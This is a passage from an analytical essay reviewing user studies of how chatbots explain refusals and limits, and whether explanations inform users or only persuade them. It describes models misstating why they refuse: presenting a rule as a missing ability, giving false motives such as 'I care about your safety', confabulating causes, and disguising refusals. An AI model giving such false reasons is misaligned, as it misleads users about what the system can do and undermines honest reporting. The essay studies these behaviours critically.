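| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Models most often give ethical reasons for refusing harmful requests, but ethical refusals remained the least popular after Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the length of the replies and their similarity to the prompt. They lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for technical refusals. One explanation Pasch offers is that a technical refusal implies only that the system lacks an ability, whereas an ethical one can sound like a judgement of the user.

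However, the votes can't establish this. The classifier sorts refusals by their apparent grounds, and some replies state none. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal, given to someone who asked how to hack a computer, is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." The two groups also contain different requests. People who ask for today's gold price may react differently to a refusal than people who ask for a crude joke, whatever reason comes with it.

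The website's format matters too, because voters saw a second reply next to the refusal, while in ordinary use people see only the refusal. If the other model had answered, the refusal looked unnecessary. The comparison may also have been unfair to some technical refusals, because a model with no live data can win the vote against an honest "I don't have access to real-time data" by making up a price.

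People were somewhat more forgiving of ethical refusals when the reason was obvious. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful 30% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. The refusals won 11% of the time on those prompts and 7% on the rest, which included harmless jokes and questions about cheating in video games. On prompts about illegal activity, they won 15% of the time. These results fit the idea that people accept a moral reason more readily when it suits the request. But when a request is dangerous, the competing model may have refused too, which makes it easier for a refusal to win.

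Longer ethical refusals also won more comparisons. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a 9-point increase in the share won, while length made no significant difference for technical refusals. A longer refusal may contain a reason, an alternative or just more polite wording, and Pasch's data don't distinguish between these.

If a model loses fewer votes for saying "I can't" than "I won't", developers who train on votes may reward it for presenting a rule as a missing ability. Pasch did not test whether this happens.

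### Refusals in conversations about mental health

Ratings and votes show whether people liked a refusal but not what they thought had caused it. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing this in *Beyond the Single Turn*. They surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had encountered refusals, and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals.

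The users took refusals as signs of whether they had done something wrong, rather than as neutral statements about the system. One woman said she felt shame the first time a chatbot told her she had brought up something inappropriate. She preferred a message from Replika, a companion chatbot, that said "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic," because it put the fault in the system.

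Replika's message that it was "still learning" could easily be false. If its developer had decided that the chatbot should avoid the topic, it would not be learning to discuss it, and a user who checked back a month later would be disappointed. Nobody in the study checked whether the message was true. The example shows that people can like a reason because it spares them blame, whether or not it is true.

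The interviewees had their own theories about why chatbots refused:

- One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it was "not able to give medical advice". He thought it had misread a personal remark as a medical question, and he began to wonder what the company might do with his information.
- A woman who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance thought it refused to discuss her religious practices because of Western assumptions built into it. She also thought that abrupt refusals came from the company and not from the main system.
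- Another man came to see refusals as a response to his mood. "If it shuts me down, it tells me I'm getting too worked up," he said, and this made him feel better.

Any of these theories could be right. The first describes a common kind of error, and the second resembles what happens when a separate filter blocks a message. The third is more doubtful, because a filter might react to a single word regardless of the user's mood, in which case the man would be drawing a conclusion about his own mental state from a keyword. People still act on such theories. The woman who blamed Western assumptions switched to Gemini, which she found more willing to guide her.

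The interviews also suggest a drawback to disguised refusals. The woman who liked Replika's message said that gentle changes of subject may feel kinder to newcomers, but that regular users come to see them as "camouflage". She preferred abrupt refusals because they at least showed her that something she had said was "tripping the system". In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, each participant saw only one disguised refusal, so nobody had the chance to become suspicious of them.

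Six users are too few to show how common these reactions are, and people with strong feelings about refusals were probably more likely to volunteer. In the survey, users rated refusal scenarios at 3.64, or slightly harmful, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), while professionals rated them at 4.07. The scenarios came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences.

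### Did users learn why the system refused?

In the experiments by Nahar and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, the experimental design caused each refusal, so participants could not have learned the real cause from the stated reason. Pasch studied real refusals on Chatbot Arena but had no record of their causes or of what voters believed about them. Tang and colleagues recorded beliefs about real refusals but couldn't compare them with the causes, which were hidden inside commercial products.

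To test those beliefs, researchers would need a system whose reasons for refusing they control. They could, for example, give the farm supplier's assistant a rule that limits it to orders and deliveries, then have people ask it about storage. One group would see a refusal with no reason, another would see the true reason ("The supplier has limited me to orders and deliveries"), and a third would see a false but plausible one ("Storing these products together could be dangerous"). The researchers would then ask everyone why the assistant had refused, whether explaining their good intentions would help, and whether a different chatbot might answer.

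Satisfaction ratings could be misleading in such a test. People might find the warning about danger more considerate than the supplier's rule and rate it higher, even if it gave them a less accurate idea of what to do next.

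## Whether explanations inform users or only persuade them

An explanation informs a user if it makes her better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or at predicting what the system will do. It persuades her if it makes her accept more answers, or feel surer of them, whether or not the answers are right. One explanation can do both. Suppose a user accepts 60% of a chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If explanations raise those figures to 75% and 65%, they have only persuaded her. If the figures rise to 75% and 52% instead, the explanations have mostly informed her, although she now accepts slightly more wrong answers.

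A rise in users' overall accuracy doesn't show whether explanations informed them or only persuaded them. When a system is usually right, anything that makes users agree with it more often will also make them right more often.

### Explanations before chatbots

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) reports that throughout earlier research on explainable AI, explanations seemed to help people, but the AI would have done better alone. In one of the studies reviewed, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, an AI system did so 87% of the time, and people who saw the AI's predictions and explanations did so 75% of the time.

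Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering questions from a law school admission test. Of the 1,626 participants, those who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that mattered most. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

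On the beer reviews and the admission test, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help. Explanations written by a person did not do significantly better than the AI's.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, measured understanding instead of accuracy. They built a music recommender and gave 17 people up to eight recommended songs each, with explanations on paper of how the system had chosen them. Because they had built the system, they could control how truthful each explanation was (soundness) and how much of the system it covered (completeness).

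People who received highly sound and highly complete explanations had three of the four best mental-model scores. People who received explanations that reduced every choice to a single feature of the song gave the three lowest trust ratings. "It says loudness again," one of them complained. With only four or five people per version, these results are only suggestive. But even a true explanation can leave people with false beliefs about a system. All 17 participants at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although a sheet in front of them listed everything it used.

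### Surer, but hardly better at predicting

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a starter question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One starter question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up was whether they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. In a later phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the starter question.

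Average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, with small differences between types of follow-up question:

| How the researchers produced the follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% | 0 |
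| Changed a condition, as with the modified Oscars | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Added supporting facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Made a word like "all" stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% | +2 |

Hong and Roth describe the improvement as modest and uneven, and conclude that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves. Even this may overstate the result. Each row covers 100 questions, so the largest gain is six predictions, and the total gain across the table is about 15 in 700. They report no significance test. If more than about 60 of the 700 predictions switched between right and wrong, in either direction, a net gain of 15 could be due to chance.

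The explanations also always came in the later phase, which apparently repeated the same questions. Seeing each question a second time could by itself have made participants slightly more accurate and more confident. The written guidelines may also have raised their confidence by describing the text as an explanation of the robot's reasoning about the follow-up question, when it was about the starter question.

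Still, participants' confidence rose by much more than their accuracy plausibly did. With explanations, their average rating was between "confident" and "very confident", but they got more than a third of the predictions wrong, compared with half for random guessing. On the questions with a changed condition, they did worse than chance.

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations removed 11% to 36.5% of the errors other AI models made when predicting a model's decisions. The comparable figure for people in this study is about 5%, although the tasks and models differed. In Hong and Roth's study, which also tested AI predictors, most of the improvement came from the predictors guessing more often, because declining to guess counted as an error.

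Participants' comments suggest that an explanation informs users when it names a criterion that also applies to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict what GPT-4 would say about how many students are guaranteed lunch. But a vivid detail could lead people away from a correct first guess, and Hong and Roth describe explanations like this as "persuasive but not diagnostic". For example, one participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

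### Arguments for an answer, and against it

Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge answers they can't easily check. They showed high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's highly competitive engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem. They were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the AI's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer.

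| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | All answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 58.5% | 43.6% |
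| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 57.3% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support as sharp a contrast between kinds of explanation as they draw. They conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did. One-sided arguments raised acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%, with acceptance of right answers rising by about 14 points and acceptance of wrong ones by only 4. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation.

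The researchers attribute the high false trust in the group without explanations to that group's limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups presumably knew no more. If an explanation helped those people overcome their lack of knowledge even slightly, it informed them.

However, the study is too small to establish this. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives a margin of error of 13 to 14 points for each difference in the table, so even the increase from 6 to 21 could be chance. The study is also too small to establish that one-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers. Two-sided arguments had the most promising results, because people who saw them accepted the same share of answers as people who saw no arguments, but more of the answers they accepted were right.

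A one-sided argument may have informed people more when they were better able to test it. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, false trust was 37.3% with a one-sided argument and 51.0% with no explanation. On problems they said they could not solve, the rates were 53.6% and 54.3% respectively, so the argument made almost no difference. These comparisons are based on even fewer judgements.

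Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments. V3 received only the problem, R1's answer and an instruction to explain why the answer was correct, with no information about how R1 had reached it. These readers could therefore find an account of the AI's reasoning plausible even when it was not based on that reasoning.

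### Sources, contradictions and unasked questions

A larger experiment found clearer signs of persuasion. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

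| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw no explanations or sources agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, as in the study by Palod and colleagues, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as we would expect if they informed people rather than only persuading them.

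Only 119 of the 308 participants ever opened a source, though. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. Part of that difference may be because more careful people open more links.

Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 65% to 28%, almost the same drop as when it was right. Agreement rates don't measure this effect, which matters because a user who accepts a wrong answer but keeps asking questions may still discover the mistake.

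People noticed some flaws in the explanations, but they usually agreed with wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted themselves, as three of the twelve did. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Some of that gap may reflect the particular questions, since only three had self-contradictory explanations.

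Other experiments with planted errors suggest that people often judge an explanation by its conclusion or its style. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI's reasoning about moral scenarios after inserting omissions, contradictions and invented details into the reasoning. People's trust often depended on whether they agreed with the outcome, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. A confident tone made them examine the reasoning less closely but barely changed how much they agreed with it or said they trusted it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that, in a study of 50 people, the formats participants preferred for displaying reasoning were not the ones that best helped them find errors.

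### False explanations seen alone

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, varied whether the explanation was honest. They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. The AI's suggestions came in 11 styles. The researchers had asked the model to justify its headline in the ordinary way for some styles and to give a completely false account of its reasoning for others. One style only claimed that the AI had thought deeply before choosing.

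When people rated the suggestions one at a time, their trust did not differ significantly between explanation styles, and the average rating was close to 4 out of 5. When they compared suggestions side by side, they ranked the deliberately false explanations below the ordinary ones, and the empty claim of deep thought below both. People could therefore detect a difference in quality only when they had something to compare.

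This finding is limited because a headline has no single right answer, participants lost nothing by trusting a bad one, and the absence of a significant difference doesn't prove that trust was equal. Sharma and colleagues also note that they only assumed the ordinary explanations reflected the model's actual reasoning. The experiment compared a model told to lie about its reasons with a model told to give them, and nobody knows how much their explanations differed in faithfulness.

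The difference between the two kinds of rating still matters, because people usually see one reply at a time. It may also help explain why people in the music study distrusted the oversimplified explanations. They saw the same implausible reason for song after song and could compare it with what they heard.

### From explained answers to explained limits

None of these experiments tested an explanation of a limit. Most of the explanations supported an answer, and Kim and colleagues define an explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. A reader can compare such an explanation with what she already knows, or look for a step that doesn't follow. To the extent that explanations informed people in the study by Palod and colleagues, they probably did so in this way. A reason for a refusal gives the reader much less to check. She is more like the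 participants who couldn't solve the problem, among whom a one-sided argument barely affected false trust.

A persuasive explanation of a limit could lead people to give up on something the system can do, whereas persuasive explanations of wrong answers lead to overreliance. If a reason for refusing discourages follow-up questions as strongly as Theta's explanations did, the farm manager might never try rewording her question.

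But that effect may be weaker when a system explains why it can't help. Theta's explanations came with an answer, so people may have stopped asking because they thought they had what they needed. Someone whose request has failed still needs an answer. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, adding a reason to a refusal made people only slightly less dissatisfied and didn't detectably change their opinion of the system, which suggests that reasons persuade less when they come with bad news.

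Hong and Roth's study used the task closest to what a user faces after a refusal, which is predicting the system's next reply. Participants did best with explanations that stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. A true reason for a refusal can state such a criterion. For example, "I only handle orders and deliveries" would let the farm manager predict how the assistant will respond to questions about invoices, seed prices and storage. The false reason that the products are dangerous also supplies a criterion, but it would mislead her, and she would probably feel just as sure of her predictions.

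## Which statements of limits help users

An assistant that can't report why it refused a request can still tell a user what it won't provide and where they might get it instead. Hedges that match a model's measured confidence also help because they show users which answers to check, even though they don't explain the uncertainty.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers judge self-explanations partly by whether they are actionable, meaning that they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. The paper argues that these highly plausible explanations can be highly actionable even though their faithfulness is questionable. In its medical example, a model presents the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor. The doctor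 can compare that evidence with the patient's records, so it matters little whether the text describes how the model works. Two-sided explanations gave promising results when Palod and colleagues tested them on exam problems.

One objection is that a useful falsehood still misleads people about the system. The bookkeeper who believed her chatbot had a tax database relied on the chatbot sensibly until she started waiting for an update that would never come. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede much of this, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and that actionability is a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it".

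This concession weakens their main claim. If people can safely act only on faithful explanations, then a user who can't tell whether an explanation is faithful can't tell whether to act on it. Their position is easier to defend for statements that don't claim to give a cause. Whether "This app can't pass photographs to me" is true depends on the app, and the manager can respond by typing out the product names even if something else caused the refusal.

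The paper is an opinion piece. It reports no experiments of its own but proposes some, including one that compares the decisions people make with and without explanations.

### A true reason that doesn't help

An explanation can give the true reason for a decision without helping the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied language models that explain decisions made by a separate set of written rules, rather than the models' own behaviour. With this design, the causes of each decision are known exactly, and a program can calculate whether acting on an explanation would change the decision.

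One of the cases uses US rules for public housing. A family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Each fact bars the family from public housing on its own. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, received the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit. That is true, and the model cited the correct regulation. The table shows what happens if the family acts on different explanations:

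| Reason in the explanation | Assets after the family acts | Owns a suitable home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Under the limit | Yes | Denied |
| Home | Over the limit | No | Denied |
| Assets and home | Under the limit | No | Allowed |

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. The exact definition treats an application x as a list of features, such as assets and home ownership, and the rules as a function D that returns ALLOW or DENY. Let C be the features that the explanation cites and G the features that define the request itself, such as which student grant someone is applying for. The person can then change only the features in C that are not in G:

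Δ = C \ G

The explanation is recourse-valid if there is some application y that matches x on every feature outside Δ and for which D(y) = ALLOW.

A set of features is a reason if their current values guarantee a denial whatever the other features are, and no smaller subset of them would. It follows that, with the request held fixed, an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when Δ includes at least one feature from every reason. If Δ misses a reason completely, the request will still be denied however the person changes the features in Δ. In the housing case the reasons are {assets} and {home}, so citing only the assets misses {home}.

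This problem is built into many sets of rules. Arunkumar V turned seven real rule sets into programs, covering food assistance, student aid, public housing and access to software. In six, no single reason was enough for recourse in at least 95% of the denials where two or more reasons applied. In the seventh, the reasons all involved the same fact about the person's role, so citing any one was enough.

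### How often models give usable reasons

Arunkumar V tested 20 models on denials with several reasons. The share of explanations that were recourse-valid depended heavily on the model:

| Models | Recourse-valid explanations |
|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8–21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| 4 open models with 27–32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| 5 commercial models from the Claude and GPT-6 families | 92–99% |

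The best current models therefore rarely make Gemma's mistake when they can read the rules. They do worse when many reasons apply. With four or more, the commercial models averaged 84%.

Checking whether an explanation is true doesn't show whether acting on it would help. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would have left the person denied even if they acted on them. Three AI judges rated 84–89% of explanations as correct or nearly so, but those ratings barely separated the explanations that would help from those that wouldn't. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97.

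Arunkumar V found that telling three small models to say what the person should change made almost no difference. Telling models to name every rule that caused the denial worked much better, raising the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with the most room to improve.

A model does much worse when it isn't given the rules. Without the text of the policy, Gemma-4-31B, the best of the open models, fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on the housing cases. A chatbot that has to explain a block by an outside filter is in a similar position, and it may not even have been told that there was a filter.

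Recourse validity is also a generous measure, because an explanation counts as valid if any change to the facts it cites would get the request allowed, even a change it never suggests. Arunkumar V therefore had 13 models address the applicant directly, and then applied exactly the changes they proposed. Depending on the model, the advice got the request allowed in 8–56% of cases, although 37–95% of the explanations were recourse-valid. No real applicants took part, so these figures show what would happen to someone who followed the advice exactly. Real people might misread it or ask a sensible follow-up question.

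### When nothing the user changes will help

A chatbot's refusal can work the same way. Suppose the supplier's app passes only text to the model, and the supplier's prompt also limits the assistant to questions about orders and deliveries. The manager sends her photograph of the labels, and the assistant truthfully replies, "I can't see photographs." She types out both labels, and the assistant refuses again because of the supplier's rule.

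Naming both reasons wouldn't get her an answer here either. She is asking for storage advice, so that advice belongs to G, and requesting it is enough by itself to trigger the rule. She could get a reply by asking about a delivery, but that would be a different request. The useful statement is that nothing she types into this app will get her storage advice.

Such dead ends are common in benefit rules. Arunkumar V also held fixed the facts that applicants can't reasonably change, such as citizenship. With those facts fixed, 86% of the possible housing denials with several reasons couldn't be reversed by any change the applicant could make. This figure counts every combination of facts equally, so it isn't the rate among real applicants. The study didn't measure whether models tell people when no change would help.

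Listing every reason also has drawbacks. A long list is harder to use, and according to official guidance for lenders on US credit decisions, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. Where a rule protects something, a full list also helps an attacker probe it. For benefit decisions, Arunkumar V recommends that explanations name every reason or at least say that more than one applies. For an ordinary request, a chatbot could say "That isn't the only reason" without disclosing any confidential rule, which would have saved the manager from typing out two labels.

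### Who is in a position to know

The assistant doesn't have to be the one that explains a limit. The app can show a notice of its own, and the company that trained the model can publish its rules. Each has access to different facts:

| Where the statement comes from | What it can report | What it usually can't report |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its system prompt, its list of tools and the conversation it receives | Whether a filter will block its reply, or what appears on the user's screen |
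| A notice in the app | Whether the photograph reached the model, which tools are switched on, whether a filter stopped the message | Why the model itself declined |
| The developer's published rules | What the developer wants the model to refuse, and which limits users can change | Which rule applied to this request, and whether the model followed it |

OpenAI (2025) describes several of these gaps in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. When another company builds an app on an OpenAI model, the model cannot know whether there is a user other than that company, or how its messages relate to what such a user sees. The company may also lack information, because OpenAI can add instructions that the company never sees, and the company may not receive the model's hidden reasoning. If the company tells its customers why the assistant refused a request, it could therefore be guessing too.

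In long conversations, a notice from the app is sometimes better than a first-person statement from the model. ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that has become too long for the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know which parts are still available to it. The model may have no sign that anything is missing, so it could wrongly say "you never told me that." The app could mark exactly where the text available to the model begins.

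The app's notice has to look different from the model's messages, though, or users may take it for the model's own account. "Our safety filter stopped this message" is as short as "I'm not able to discuss that" and names the part of the system responsible. When the model itself declines because of its training, the app can report only the refusal. The developer's rules may suggest a likely reason but can't confirm it.

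This division of labour follows from what each party can observe. Only an experiment with users could show whether they would find a notice more believable, or easier to understand, than a chatbot's own statement.

### What developers ask of models that decline

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to say when they are declining a request. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model that can't fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly, then follow the remaining instructions or, if it can't proceed, refuse. This duty appears in the chapter on the chain of command, which ranks the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so the duty probably still applies. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should always be willing to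 tell users what it can't help with. Zheng and colleagues recommend vague replies that hide a refusal, which would be hard to reconcile with either document.

Neither duty includes giving a reason, and OpenAI's rule refers to exceptions for privileged information, so a model may have to withhold a confidential instruction.

For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI promises to be open about "the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", but mainly outside the conversation, by publishing the Model Spec. It also promises further openness when it significantly changes the models' behaviour, for instance because of a local law. The refusals Pan and Xu quoted from Chinese models contained no such disclosure. OpenAI's promises are among the Spec's red-line principles, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the 2026 version.

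The farm manager may not benefit from these principles, because OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow them but doesn't require it. If the supplier's app runs on an OpenAI model, the supplier can keep its rule secret.

Under OpenAI's standard of honesty, a model may say "I can't tell you why" but may not deliberately give a false account of its knowledge or actions. The standard doesn't rule out confabulation, because the falsehood is unintentional. Training on self-reports might reduce such mistakes, although the gains often don't extend beyond the tasks used in training. A developer could also use a cruder rule that allows the model to name a cause only if it can point to that cause in the text it has received.

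Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, which isn't always how they do behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' rules, mainly by having a company's own model judge the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on the constitution Anthropic then had, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules. Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the scores show why a user shouldn't assume that a published rule explains a particular refusal.

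### One refusal, written three ways

Suppose again that the supplier's prompt limits the assistant to orders and deliveries, and that this rule is the only cause of the refusal. The manager has typed out the names of her two pesticides and asked whether they can share a shed. The assistant could replace "I'm unable to help with that" with any of these:

- **A claimed motive:** "I'm not comfortable answering this because I care about your safety, and storing these products together could be dangerous."
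- **A fact about the app:** "In this app I only handle orders and deliveries, so I can't advise on storage."
- **A next step:** "I can't advise on storage here. Section 7 of each product's safety data sheet covers it, and the manufacturer can answer questions."

| Version | Claim | Can the manager verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The assistant is uncomfortable and cares about her safety | No |
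| Motive | The products could be dangerous together | Yes, from the safety data sheets, but this wouldn't show why the assistant refused |
| Fact | The assistant handles only orders and deliveries here | Yes, if the supplier confirms it |
| Fact | That rule is why it refused | Partly, by asking how to store seed, which the rule also excludes but which isn't dangerous |
| Next step | It won't advise on storage here | Partly, by asking another storage question |
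| Next step | Section 7 covers storage | Yes, by opening the sheet |
| Next step | The manufacturer can answer questions | Yes, by calling |

The first version is probably the warmest, and its one checkable claim makes the rest sound better supported than it is. If she confirms that the products are dangerous together, she may think she has confirmed the motive too.

The second version gives her the most accurate picture of the assistant, but only if the supplier is willing to disclose the rule and the rule is the real cause. If a filter had stopped her message instead, the second version would be false, while the third would still send her to the right page of the safety data sheet.
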